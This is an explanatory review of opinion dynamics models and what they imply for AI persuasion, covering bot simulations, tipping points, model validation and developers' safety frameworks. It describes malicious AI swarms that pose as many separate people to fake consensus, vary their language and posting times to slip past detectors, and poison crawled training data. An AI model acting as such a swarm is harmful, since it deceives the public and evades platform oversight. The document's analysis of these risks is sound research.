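Simulations of bots (automated accounts) can show what extra accounts add when they all push the same position. *Are social bots a real threat?* (Ross, Pilz and colleagues, 2019) models the "spiral of silence", in which people who think they are in the minority stop speaking and so make their side look even smaller. Opinions began evenly divided, and without bots each side won half the time. According to The Star's *How social bots tip the scales in public debate on social media* (2019), bots making up 2% to 4% of participants were enough to raise their side's chance of winning to 66%, with the share needed depending on their position in the network and how densely it was connected.

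This result is about the opinions people express, which may differ from what they think. A 66% chance of success also leaves the bots far from controlling the outcome. In the same model, the best-connected participant determined the outcome in 60% to 70% of runs, so one prominent person could matter as much as the bots did. An evenly divided debate is also the easiest kind to tip. Cabrera, in *The influence of community structure on opinion expression*, found that a spiral of silence is more likely to spread through the whole population when communities have more links to each other. The paper also found that a minority opinion can survive when there are many small communities.

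More reach can reduce a bot's success. *The strength of weak bots* (Keijzer and Mäs, 2021) put one bot among 144 simulated people, each connected to their 12 nearest neighbours on a ring. Everyone held three beliefs, and the chance that a person adopted a belief from a contact equalled the share of beliefs the two already had in common. The bot's beliefs never changed, and one of them was new to the population, so that belief could spread only from the bot.

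When the bot sent 15% of all messages and had direct links to 5% of people, about 84% of the population adopted its belief, nearly all of them without ever hearing from it. When it had links to 95% of people, about 77% did. The bot with more links quickly made some people resemble it and left others with nothing in common with it, and the two groups then stopped influencing each other. The bot with fewer links changed its contacts slowly enough that they could still persuade their friends. In Hegselmann's model, which uses a confidence range, radical groups lost followers for the same reason.

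The most connected and most active bots still won over many people, so their extra effort gained them little but did not ruin their influence. Weakly connected bots also had less predictable results. The effect persisted when Keijzer and Mäs let everyone broadcast to all their contacts at once, and when they replaced some local links with random ones. But it depends on people ignoring anyone who shares none of their beliefs. Under DeGroot's rule, a better-connected bot would simply work faster.

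How often an account posts also affects its influence. In *Not Everyone Has a Voice, or an Ear, on Social Media*, Theologis, Gionis and colleagues (2026) change the Friedkin-Johnsen rule so that people post and read only some of the time. When a contact doesn't post, the reader shifts that contact's weight to their own previous opinion. Suppose someone who reads in every round gives equal weight to 99 people and one AI account. If the people post in one round out of ten and the AI posts in every round, the AI supplies 0.01 of the reader's total weight and the people together supply 0.099 on average. The AI's share of outside influence is then about 9%, compared with 1% if everyone posted in every round.

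Simulations with language models suggest that one widely seen AI persuader can substitute for many. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, used language models to play Reddit users with realistic histories, and added AI agents that argued against the majority. In a debate about abortion with 200 simulated users, 5 or 20 opposing agents had no detectable effect. An effect appeared with 40 agents and grew with 80 and 160. But in a population of 50, a single agent that everyone could see raised the share opposed to abortion from 10% to 43%, and a single agent that half the users could see raised it to 23%.

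The effect varied widely between topics. Eighty agents raised opposition to capitalism from 2% to 35%, but opposition to feminism only from 0% to 0.5%. Without the agents, more of the simulated users ended up supporting capitalism (89%) than feminism (80%), so the size of a majority was evidently a poor predictor of how firmly it would hold. Most of the shift disappeared when He and colleagues withdrew the agents after 10 rounds, but it largely remained when they withdrew them after 30.

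The simulated people in these results are all language models, which may drift towards positions of their own, as the agents in the paired debates did. So the experiments are better evidence of how the settings compare than of how many accounts it would take to sway a human population.

A recommendation algorithm can extend an account's influence further. In *Bots influence opinion dynamics without direct human-bot interaction*, a single simulated bot substantially changed the population's average opinion by affecting what the algorithm recommended to everyone else. *Information Pollution by Social Bots* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019) found that getting followers in a critical fraction of the network mattered more to a simulated campaign than attention-grabbing content.

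Older influence campaigns often reached few people. During the Russian Internet Research Agency's operation on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures to its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) cites this result but argues that the need for human labour limited such operations and that AI could remove much of this limit.

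### Swarms that look like separate people

Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have persistent identities and memories, coordinate towards shared goals while varying their tone, adapt to how people respond, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. In an opinion dynamics model, such a swarm has one position, though its readers may respond to it as if it had many.

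Suppose a person gives equal weight to each of 20 friends and to any other account in a discussion. If one AI account joins, the AI weight is 1/21, or about 0.05. If twenty join, it is 0.5. If everyone in the two communities were in this situation and the accounts argued for 0.8, one account would raise the long-run average opinion by 0.04 and twenty would raise it by about 0.22. An openly labelled assistant that made the same argument twenty times might persuade people a little more each time, but nobody would mistake it for twenty people. In one earlier study that Cau and colleagues cite, groups of AI agents shifted users' stated opinions more than single agents.

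Schroeder and colleagues call the impression of agreement that a swarm creates a "synthetic consensus". Agreement is good evidence only if people reached their views independently, so a reader who treats a swarm's accounts as separate sources counts one source many times. In the lock-in model of Qiu and colleagues, the AI similarly counted its users' evidence twice. A swarm could also plant the same claim in communities that rarely interact, so that the claim appears to have support on both sides of a political divide.

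Schroeder and colleagues make clear that these harms are possible but have not been observed. Whether the harms occur depends on how platforms rank posts and whether they remove coordinated accounts. Detectors look for accounts that behave too much alike, so agents that vary their language and posting times would be harder to catch. *IO Factory* (2026), a simulator for such campaigns, measures the effect of a campaign as a whole, however many accounts it uses. It compares how far a simulated population moves towards the campaign's goal with and without the campaign's operators.

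Each side could deploy its own swarm, and the averaging models predict that equal swarms cancel out. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that the contest would be equal. Social media often rewards outrage and fear, and campaigners who refuse to impersonate people or exploit their emotions would give up the methods that make swarms effective. In the models, the more scrupulous side would have less weight with the same number of accounts.

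Swarms could also make rival assistants more alike. Schroeder and colleagues describe a pro-Kremlin network called "Pravda" that copied articles across hundreds of websites that few people visited, apparently so that AI companies' web crawlers would collect them. If several companies trained on those pages, one campaign could shift all their assistants in the same direction, which would raise ρ even if no company chose a position.

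### Proportional influence and tipping points

In the voter model, even a tiny group of people who never change their minds eventually wins everyone over if it has no committed opponents. In other models, such a group has almost no effect until it passes a critical size. The outcomes differ because the models differ in how many contacts it takes to change someone's mind.

Let c be the share of the population that is permanently in favour, and y the total share in favour, including them. Everyone else starts out against. If people copy one random contact, opponents switch at a rate of (1 − y)·y and persuadable supporters switch back at a rate of (y − c)·(1 − y). Support therefore grows at a rate of c·(1 − y), which is positive until everyone agrees. Doubling the committed group doubles this rate, so the group's influence is proportional to its size.

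Now suppose that people check two random contacts and switch only if both hold the other view. The rates become (1 − y)·y² and (y − c)·(1 − y)². With 10% of people committed, an opponent finds two supporters only about 1% of the time, while a new convert finds two opponents almost 80% of the time and switches back. The rates balance when

2y² − (1 + c)·y + c = 0

This equation has a solution only if c is at most 3 − 2√2, or about 17.2%. Above that share nothing stops the growth. In a very large, fully mixed population, the results are:

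| Committed share | Other people in favour if one contact is enough | Other people in favour if it takes two |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Everyone, eventually | 0.3% |
| 10% | Everyone, eventually | 1.7% |
| 17% | Everyone, eventually | 12% |
| 18% | Everyone, eventually | Everyone, eventually |

The best-known threshold, 10%, comes from a related model in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011). People hold one of two views or both. In each meeting, a speaker states one view. If the listener already holds it, both people drop the other view. Otherwise, the listener adds it. Once about 10% of a fully mixed population is permanently committed to one view, everyone else adopts it quickly, even in a large population. Below 10%, the expected wait grows exponentially with population size, so a large population would in practice never change.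 The model assumes that the other side has no committed members and that nobody has an innate opinion to return to.

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) looked for a threshold among real people in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They put 194 participants into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs saw a picture of a face and earned money if they gave it the same name. After a group had settled on a name, confederates began to insist on another. The confederates made up between 15% and 35% of a group. Their name took over when they reached about 25%, and smaller minorities failed.

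Players in the experiment had no prior reason to prefer one name, and they lost money when they failed to agree. People don't lose money for disagreeing about abortion, and they have many more reasons for their views. Ten groups are also too few to estimate the threshold precisely. The experiment is good evidence that thresholds exist for conventions such as which word or app to use, but much weaker evidence that a quarter of a population could reverse a political opinion.

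*Consensus versus persistence of disagreement in opinion formation* (Colaiori and Castellano, 2018) explains why the share of committed supporters needed to win over a population varies. In its general model, people can be in favour, against or undecided. If arguments between ordinary people who disagree tend on balance to create supporters, any number of committed supporters eventually wins. If they mostly leave people undecided, the population can jump abruptly to agreement once the committed group passes a critical size. If they strongly favour the other side, dissent shrinks gradually to zero as the committed group grows.

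Similar biases matter more when there is a threshold. Suppose five companies' assistants each supply 4% of the contacts that people have, under the rule that takes two contacts. If all five lean the same way, they act like a committed 20% and eventually win everyone over. If two of the five lean the other way, fewer than 3% of people change their minds, whereas the same split under the voter model would leave 60% in favour. Shared training data could be enough to make the assistants lean the same way, even if the companies don't coordinate.

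A swarm might only need to supply a quarter of the contacts in a small group, not in a whole country. Eight accounts make up more than 25% of a discussion group of 30. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that swarms could work at the edges of social networks, where political mobilisation often begins. If a swarm persuades one small group, whether the change spreads depends on the links between groups, and Keijzer and Mäs show how a persuader that is too successful locally can cut those links.

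AI agents also have tipping points. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, told agents what share of their peers disagreed with them and asked whether they would change their answer. The agents barely responded to low levels of disagreement but switched sharply past a threshold. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash needed more than 70% of its peers to disagree, while OpenAI's GPT-4o mini switched when only a minority disagreed. Newer models may behave differently. If people increasingly debate alongside agents, the size of the minority that can tip a discussion will depend partly on which companies' models take part.

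## How well the models have predicted real opinion change

The predictions of tipping points, lasting splits and amplified shifts all follow from rules that modellers chose. One way to judge those rules is to check whether they reproduce past opinion changes.

Starnini and colleagues distinguish calibration from validation. *Calibration* means estimating a model's parameters, such as stubbornness or the confidence range, from data. *Validation* means testing the model's predictions, most strictly against data that were not used in the calibration. For example, a modeller could calibrate a model by finding the confidence range that best reproduces the changes between 2010 and 2016, then validate it by checking whether it predicts the 2018 answers from the 2016 answers. Such tests are rare. *D-MODD* (2026), which measures how likely users of a large social network are to change their opinion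 given the one they hold, reports that researchers have calibrated few models on records of real behaviour over time.

### Four models and the European Social Survey

Moor-Smith and Carpentras (2026), in *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models*, applied the same test to four models: the Deffuant model, the Hegselmann-Krause model, one that Carpentras and colleagues had earlier derived from experiments, and one by Duggins that combines several psychological effects, including conformity and intolerance of distant views.

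Each model receives the distribution of answers from one survey round and has to produce the distribution in the next. Its error is the average distance that people's answers would have to move along the scale to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. Moor-Smith and Carpentras add up the errors over all rounds and compare the total with that of the no-change model, which predicts that the next round will be identical to the last:

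explained variance = 1 − (model's total error) / (no-change model's total error)

A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast as accurate as assuming no change scores 0, and a less accurate one gets a negative score. If answers shift by a total of 0.40 over several rounds and a model's errors total 0.30, the model scores 0.25.

A low score could also come from a bad fitting procedure, so they first tested the procedure on data with known parameters. For each model, they generated 100 artificial datasets of 1,000 simulated people over ten rounds, then fitted the same model to the first five rounds without giving the procedure the true parameters. When opinions moved enough, the fitted models predicted about as well as the models with the true parameters. Small amounts of added noise barely affected accuracy, except in the Duggins model, which draws new traits for every simulated person on each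 run. Even with the correct parameters, 72% of its runs did worse than the no-change model.

When opinions barely moved, or when noise hid the pattern, the procedure produced parameters that stopped opinions in the model from changing. It cut the number of meetings to almost zero, set the confidence range so low that nobody influenced anyone else, or emptied people's social circles. Moor-Smith and Carpentras call this "freezing". A frozen model makes the same forecast as the no-change model.

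They then turned to the European Social Survey, which has asked people in more than 30 countries about politics and society every two years since 2002. They used the eleven countries that had followed the standard procedure in all eleven rounds. Answers to many questions hardly changed, so they considered only those whose shifts added up to at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.03 per round. From these they picked six:

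- trust in other people in Hungary
- happiness in Portugal
- religious belief in Portugal
- attitudes to immigration in the UK
- trust in the United Nations in Slovenia
- satisfaction with democracy in Finland

Explained variance was close to zero for all four models on all six questions, and no model consistently beat the no-change forecast. The fitting procedure had again mostly chosen parameters that left opinions almost unchanged. Since the procedure had worked on simulated data with this much opinion change, Moor-Smith and Carpentras conclude that real opinions don't follow the dynamics of any of the four models.

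They also point out limits to the test. The survey samples different people in each round, so it can't follow individuals, and some of the measured change is chance. That part is probably small, because with 1,500 respondents per round, sampling alone would typically move the average by less than 0.01. A bigger problem is that the score favours models that give nearly the same result on every run. A more random model could be right about the range of possible outcomes and still score badly, just as a correct model of a die can't predict the next roll.

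Moor-Smith and Carpentras did not test the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which can make the same forecast as the no-change model. A population that follows the Friedkin-Johnsen rule and has talked about a question for years should already be at its resting point. The two communities at 0.264 and 0.536 would each keep giving the same answers in every round, even though conversation has closed about a third of the original gap between them. So the success of the no-change model doesn't show that people have no influence on one another.

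Starnini and colleagues report that opinion distributions in the European Social Survey differ less from year to year than they do between countries or topics. But surveys that follow the same people find that individuals often change their answers. The Friedkin-Johnsen rule accounts for the stable distributions but not for the individual changes. A voter model with many committed people on each side accounts for both, because the others keep switching while the share of people holding each opinion stays nearly constant.

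### Changes that come from outside

The four models also include only people's influence on one another. Under Deffuant's rule, two people who meet move equal distances towards each other, so no meeting can change the population's average. Suppose a scandal lowers everyone's trust in an institution by 0.05. The no-change model has an error of 0.05. Deffuant's model always predicts the old average, so its error is at least 0.05 whatever its parameters, and it can do no better than leave everyone's opinion unchanged. The Hegselmann-Krause rule can move the average a little when opinions bunch unevenly, but the direction depends on the bunching, not on the scandal.

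Wars, recessions and changes of government can move a whole country's opinions at once, so leaving them out probably explains part of the failure. An AI persuader would also be an outside influence, but a forecaster could measure its position and reach. We can therefore learn little from the survey test about how well a model would predict the effect of a known outside source. The test casts more doubt on the forecast that conversation amplifies an AI's influence. If conversation changes national opinion over two years in the way these models describe, the effect was too small to detect among everything else that happened.

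### Small groups in the laboratory

Averaging models have done better in experiments, where researchers can measure influence directly. Adams and colleagues describe a study in which small groups judged how threatening various objects were. After the discussion, each participant divided 100 chips among the group according to how far each member had convinced them, and could keep some for themselves. The chips supply the weights in the averaging rule. Suppose someone started at 0.4, kept 20 chips, gave 30 to a person at 0.6 and gave 50 to a person at 0.9. The rule puts their new opinion at

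0.2 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.71

The researchers measured the weights instead of adjusting them to match the final opinions, so the rule could have failed. But the weights came from chips that participants handed out after the discussion, when they already knew whose view they had moved towards. The study therefore tests the averaging rule but doesn't forecast what a group will decide.

Friedkin and the engineer Francesco Bullo studied questions that have a correct answer. In earlier experiments, some groups had agreed on the truth, while in others people who began with the right answer gave it up. *How truth wins in opinion dynamics along issue sequences* (Friedkin and Bullo, 2017) offers evidence that an opinion dynamics model helps explain these mixed results. According to UC Santa Barbara, where both work, whether a group adopts a true or a false position depends on its system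 of influence.

Under the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, whether a group reaches the right answer can depend on who is stubborn. Suppose one member knows the answer, never wavers and has some influence on everyone else. If the others have no attachment to their initial opinions, they all end up with the right answer. If the member who knows the answer also has no such attachment, and gives weight to a confident colleague who is wrong and never wavers, the whole group ends up wrong. Friedkin and Bullo explain what groups did once their pattern of influence is known, which is closer to a fit than a forecast. Few political questions have an answer that one member can demonstrate to the others.

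Peralta and colleagues describe an experiment by Vande Kerckhove and colleagues that comes closer to prediction. The researchers measured how 861 people influenced one another, then used a simple model of pairwise influence to predict how the participants' opinions evolved. Starnini and colleagues count the prediction as a success. Peralta and colleagues also mention that other researchers applied a version of the Friedkin-Johnsen model to the negotiations behind the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change. Those researchers already knew that the negotiations had ended in agreement, so they were reconstructing a known outcome.

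Models with a confidence range are harder to test in this way because, as Adams and colleagues point out, the range ε is an abstract distance between opinions that an experimenter can't set for a participant. Their hidden-dot game therefore tested a different model. Its main parameter is the chance that a source is reliable, which they could set and tell the players. They fixed the model before they collected the data, and its prediction held only when the two clues were close together.

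An averaging model could describe opinion change in a small laboratory group well and still account for little of the change in national surveys over two years. The laboratory group discusses one question for a short time, and the researchers keep most outside influences away.

### From individual arguments to survey answers

Banisch and Shamon (2022), in *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments*, tried to connect individual opinion change to the distribution of opinion across a population. In their model, a person's opinion is the balance of the arguments they hold. Someone with three arguments for wind power and one against is mildly in favour, and a conversation can shift that balance by passing on a new argument. The model also assumes that people are more likely to accept arguments that fit their current view.

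The data came from a survey experiment on six ways of generating electricity. Participants gave their opinions before and after reading arguments. In an earlier paper, Banisch and Shamon had estimated the strength of the bias from how individual participants' opinions changed. They then asked whether a simulated population with a similar bias would develop the spread of opinions found in the survey.

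This model also needed more than conversation between people to match real opinion change. It matched with high accuracy only after the researchers added a source outside the population that supplied balanced arguments at random. The match was best when this source and other people had equal influence.

The bias estimated from the spread of opinions agreed with the bias estimated from individuals, which is stronger evidence than an ordinary fit. However, both estimates used the same survey experiment, and Banisch and Shamon chose the strength of the outside source to fit the data. They did not predict opinions at a later date.

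### Voter models and election results

Elections provide a much longer record. In *Is the Voter Model a model for voters?*, Fernández-Gracia, Suchecki and colleagues (2013) simulated American voters who copy a random person from their home county half the time and from the county where they work the other half. The voters sometimes copy incorrectly. Census data on commuting determine who can meet whom.

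Fernández-Gracia and colleagues looked for two patterns in presidential elections from 1980 to 2012. The national result changed from one election to the next, but the standard deviation of county results around it stayed at about 0.11. Nearby counties voted more alike than distant ones, and the similarity declined slowly with distance.

The researchers set the amount of error in copying so that the simulated spread across counties matched 0.11. With much less error, the counties grew more and more alike, and with much more, neighbouring counties stopped resembling each other. At the chosen level, the model also reproduced how resemblance between counties faded with distance and how widely results varied across congressional districts and states. The researchers had not used either pattern to set the error, so these matches partly validate the model.

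They also made one prediction over time. Starting from the 2000 results, they simulated the 2004 election and compared each county's simulated distance from the national average with the real one. For 80% of counties, the simulated distance was between 0.6 and 1.5 times the real distance, so if a county was really 10 points above the average, the model would typically put it 6 to 15 points above. For congressional districts, the ratio was between 0.9 and 1.1.

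The comparison did not include a no-change forecast, which might have done just as well. Many counties favour the same party for decades, so repeating the 2000 result would have been a hard forecast to beat in 2004. Pérez, Fernández-Gracia and colleagues (2015), in *Persistence in voting behavior*, found that the same model roughly reproduces the number and location of these long-term strongholds between 1980 and 2012.

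Fernández-Gracia and colleagues state that their model is not meant to predict who wins. Copying leaves the expected national share unchanged, and the error term represents all other influences, including local media. An AI persuader that moved the whole country would change the national average, and they say a model would need further elements, such as the effects of mass media, to explain such a change. *Social Influence with Recurrent Mobility with multiple options* (2018) points out that when a party's share is close to zero, the model's random errors can push its number of voters below zero, and proposes a corrected version.

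*Voter model can accurately predict individual opinions in online populations* (Vendeville, 2025) tested whether the voter model can identify the opinions of individuals, using retweets from the six months before the 2017 French presidential election. About 2,000 accounts of parties and other political organisations served as zealots, and everyone else copied the accounts they retweeted, in proportion to how often they retweeted them. For 92.5% of users, the model gave the highest probability to the party that human readers had assigned them from their tweets and profiles.

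Vendeville fitted no parameters, so the good match is not a result of tuning them. But the retweets and party labels come from the same period, so the model classified users and did not forecast any change. For the 73% of users who had retweeted a political organisation directly, the model was right 96.2% of the time, only slightly better than the 95.1% achieved by counting whose accounts they retweeted most. For the other 27%, its accuracy works out to a little over 80%. When Vendeville replaced retweets with mentions, the model correctly identified only 2% of far-right supporters, because people often mention opponents to attack them.

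### Galam's election forecasts

The physicist Serge Galam is one of the few modellers who have published forecasts of votes before they took place. In Galam's model, people meet in small random groups, everyone in a group adopts the majority view, and then the groups re-form. If a group is evenly divided, a prejudice that its members share decides which view they adopt.

Ties can give a minority a large advantage. Suppose everyone meets in groups of four, and every tie goes to option A. If a share p of people support A, the share after one round is

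new p = p⁴ + 4p³(1 − p) + 6p²(1 − p)²

The three terms are the chances that a group has four, three or two supporters of A. Support of 30% grows to 35%, then 43%, then 58%. Support for A dies out if it starts below the tipping point of about 23%. If ties go against A, it needs more than 77% support to survive.

Galam (2008), in *Sociophysics*, claims several successes, including the far right's result in the first round of a French presidential election, near-even votes in Germany, Italy and Mexico, and the French rejection of the European constitution in 2005. These claims vary in strength. Galam discussed the 2005 referendum in a newspaper interview three months before the vote, which makes it a true forecast. The far-right candidate, Jean-Marie Le Pen, came second in 2002 and reached the run-off, although Galam calls this a victory. Galam also counts Brexit as a success because a 2004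 paper warned that public debate in most EU countries would create majorities hostile to the union, but that paper did not name a country or a date.

In August 2016, when polls pointed to a Clinton victory, Galam argued in *The Trump phenomenon, an explanation from sociophysics* that Donald Trump could still win. In his model, a shocking statement costs a candidate support at first, but it also awakens prejudices that decide ties in the candidate's favour. The candidate recovers if support stays above the new tipping point. In one illustration, a candidate who falls to 16.4% goes on to win, while one who falls to 16.2% loses.

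The forecast was that Trump could win only if he awakened prejudices that Democrats and Republicans shared, and would lose if he used the same ones as in the primaries. Nobody measured whether he awakened shared prejudices. Galam later described the 2016 paper as showing why infuriating people was a winning strategy and added, "I did not predict his victory".

Four years later, Galam (2020), in *Will Trump win again in the 2020 election?*, used the model to forecast that Trump would win again, and kept the forecast in the published paper after Joe Biden had won. The forecast depended on each side's share of people who never change their minds and the share of ties that each side wins, and Galam estimated both from personal impressions. A referee called this "a very weak point", and Galam replied that suitable data did not exist.

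In the post-mortem, Galam blames his estimates rather than the model, saying that Biden had slightly more committed supporters than expected. If about 21,500 voters had switched across three states that Biden won by less than one percentage point, the Electoral College would have tied. But a near miss doesn't support Galam's mechanism over any other that implies a close race. In a close race, the model's predicted winner can also depend on a difference in committed supporters too small for anyone to measure. In one of the model's examples, when a side goes from having as many committed supporters as its opponent to having one percentage point fewer, its final share falls from 51% to 49%.

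*Deviations from the Majority* (2021), which extends Galam's model, credits the model with predicting the results of the 2005 referendum, Brexit and the 2016 election, and notes that it got 2020 wrong. Coin tosses would get at least three out of four right about 31% of the time. The correct predictions deserve more credit than that, since most experts expected the opposite results in 2016. But a list compiled after the events tends to leave out forgotten predictions. In 2017, for example, Galam suggested that hidden abstention could help Marine Le Pen against Emmanuel Macron, and later acknowledged that it had helped Macron.

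The forecasts also leave out any outside influence during the campaign. Galam's model takes the starting shares of support from polls, and then only conversation changes them. After a major event, the modeller measures the shares again and restarts the calculation. That works for a single debate or scandal, but an AI persuader would act throughout the campaign.

### Why a good fit does not identify the mechanism

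When Fernández-Gracia and colleagues averaged their copying rule over many voters, they got an equation in which each group's vote share moves towards the shares of the groups it mixes with, plus random noise. Apart from the noise, this is DeGroot's averaging rule applied to groups. Earlier models of electoral geography used the same kind of equation. We therefore can't tell from county results whether voters copy one person at a time or average many opinions. We can't tell from Vendeville's result either, because DeGroot's rule with fixed party accounts would give the same probabilities and classify everyone identically.

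Models can also match the same data when they differ in more than the copying rule. *Voting Contagion* (2016) reproduces county results in American presidential elections from 1920 to 2012 by letting the strength of peer influence vary between states and years, whereas Fernández-Gracia and colleagues kept their parameters constant. Simpler explanations also fit the spread of 0.11. A fully mixed voter model with ten zealots on each side produces it, and so would counties that didn't influence each other but differed in religion, income and age.

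Models with different mechanisms can fit the same opinions but predict different changes. Banisch and Shamon cite research on whether platforms divide a population by increasingly showing people content from others like themselves. Models in which people exchange arguments make completely different predictions from models in which people shift their opinions away from those of their opponents.

Even a single rule can fit the same data in several ways. Suppose that a perfect survey finds the two communities at 0.264 and 0.536, and that we know their innate opinions are 0.2 and 0.6. Each row of this table reproduces those positions exactly under the Friedkin-Johnsen rule:

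| Stubbornness | Influence from the other community | Rise in the average with a shared assistant at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6% | 0.19 |
| 0.3 | 10% | 0.076 |
| 0.5 | 23% | 0.036 |

The last column uses an AI weight of 0.1 in every row. Stubborn people who mix a lot and flexible people who rarely mix end up with the same gap in opinion, but an assistant moves the flexible people five times as far. Surveying the same communities again wouldn't distinguish these cases, because opinions have settled in all three.

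The three cases look different only when something disturbs the population. If an assistant moved everyone's opinion and then disappeared, the average would lose 10%, 30% or 50% of its remaining shift each round, depending on stubbornness. Persuasion experiments that contact participants again months later can therefore help to estimate stubbornness, which a survey of settled opinions cannot do.

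## What forecasters of AI's effects can take from the models

Most official statements about AI persuasion concern how much an AI can change one person's opinion. A forecast of national opinion also needs assumptions about who uses the AI, how long its effect lasts and how people influence one another. Opinion dynamics models make those assumptions explicit, which is useful even though their forecasts have a poor record.

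### Current forecasts and safety thresholds

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, describes two possible futures for the risk of manipulation. It could rise sharply as companies train models to persuade and people come to depend on them, or level off because persuasion is harder outside the laboratory. So far, the report finds little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or works better than human-written content. Only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classed as AI-generated.

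The experts suggest that a plateau is possible partly because people who meet several competing viewpoints may be less affected by any one of them. This is close to the models' prediction that rival persuaders cancel out, but the same rivals can drive communities apart if each has its own audience. The experts rely on experiments and reports of misuse, without a model of how opinions spread, and don't estimate how much competition would be enough to cause a plateau.

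They also cite Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that each tenfold increase in training compute adds about 1.8 points to a model's persuasive effect. The formula for repeated conversations helps to judge how much that matters. With a weight of 0.2 and weekly conversations, someone at 0.5 eventually moves half the distance to an AI that argues for 1.0. A model trained with 100 times the compute would add 3.6 points per conversation, which raises the weight to about 0.27 and the share of the distance closed to 58%. Talking to the original model every day would raise that share to 87%.

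AI developers publish safety frameworks that list the capabilities for which they would add safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, where severe harm could reasonably result. Google calls the threshold exploratory because research on the subject is at an early stage. Google DeepMind (2026) tests for manipulation by randomly assigning people to an AI or a non-AI comparison and recording their attitudes before and after. This measures the AI's direct influence but not what happens when participants talk to their friends.

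Google recommends only moderate security for such models, partly because it assumes the harm would come slowly and society could defend itself. This assumption is reasonable under the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, where opinions drift back once persuasion stops. It is less so if people have a confidence range, because camps can then outlast the persuaders that created them.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI now deals with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) quotes Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. Zvi Mowshowitz,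 in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replies that OpenAI is still responsible even if society also needs to respond. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework, so it may change again.

Whether persuasion is irremediable again depends on whether opinions drift back once it stops. OpenAI's old threshold had a different weakness. Its highest level, as quoted by Mowshowitz, required content that could "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their interests. An assistant that everyone used could change the result of a close vote while falling far short of that level.

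Other rules for AI developers also differ on whether they cover persuasion. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but none for persuasion. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires providers to always assess harmful manipulation. None of these frameworks uses a model of how opinion spreads to set its policy on persuasion.

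### Why a single number fails

Suppose that a shared assistant's position is 0.4 above the average innate opinion, as in the two-community example. Under the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, the long-run shift in the average is

0.4·(1 − λ)·a / (λ + (1 − λ)·a)

The table gives the shift for illustrative values of stubbornness and AI weight, none of them measured in a real population:

| Stubbornness, λ | a = 0.02 | a = 0.1 | a = 0.3 |
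|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.061 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.018 | 0.076 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.016 | 0.046 |

The largest shift is 86 times the smallest. Most surveys would miss the smallest, 0.003, while the largest, 0.29, would raise the two communities' average from 0.40 to 0.69. A forecaster who knew that stubbornness was between 0.2 and 0.4 and the AI weight between 0.07 and 0.14 could narrow the forecast to a shift between 0.04 and 0.14, still nearly a fourfold range.

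The result also depends on the choice of rule. Under DeGroot's rule, the long-run shift is 0.4 in every cell. Under Hegselmann and Krause's rule with a confidence range of 0.3, only community B responds to the assistant, so the average rises by 0.1. With a range below 0.2, nobody responds.

The timing is just as uncertain. Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that the distance between opinions and their resting point shrinks to at most (1 − λ)(1 − a) of its previous size in each round. With a stubbornness of 0.3 and an AI weight of 0.1, that fraction is 0.63, so 99% of the shift happens within ten rounds. The model doesn't fix the length of a round, so ten rounds could be ten weeks or ten years. The fraction is also 0.63 when stubbornness is 0.1 and the AI weight is 0.3, although the final shift is nearly four times as large. Forecasters therefore couldn't infer the total shift from how quickly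 opinion levels off.

### Predictions that need fewer numbers

Some comparisons remain the same across the whole table. An assistant at 0.8 with a random 60% of users, competing against a rival at 0, moved the average a fifth as far as it would alone. The shift itself could be anywhere from 0.0007 to 0.06, but the ratio depends only on the averaging rule, not on stubbornness or AI weight.

In the averaging model, if two groups are equally stubborn and give AI the same weight, AI widens the gap between them when the AI opinions they hear differ more between the groups than the human opinions they hear. In the two-community example, what the communities hear from people differs by 80% of the gap between them, or about 0.218. A shared assistant with a fixed position narrowed the gap because both communities heard the same opinion from it, while assistants at 0 and 0.8, each used by the nearer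 community, widened it because their positions differed by more than 0.218.

This condition helps weigh two concerns that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues raise. They worry about similarly trained models, and they warn that agreeable chatbots could harden the views each person already holds. The first effect tends to narrow the gap between communities, and the second tends to widen it. If an assistant moves toward each user's opinion by a fraction c of the distance between them, the opinions it expresses to the two communities differ by c times the communities' gap. It therefore narrows the gap if c is below 0.8 and widens it if c is above 0.8. The chatbot in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues moved about a third of the distance, so in this example it would bring people closer together.

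### What to measure and which early signs to look for

The AI weight is the most obvious quantity to measure, but it has to be measured in ordinary use. Experiments so far imply weights from 0.005 a week for discreet persuasion to about 0.2 for an open debate. How long the effect lasts matters as much and may differ between topics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists an experiment in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 points, and the effect persisted two months later. The political shifts in Britain shrank by more than half in one month.

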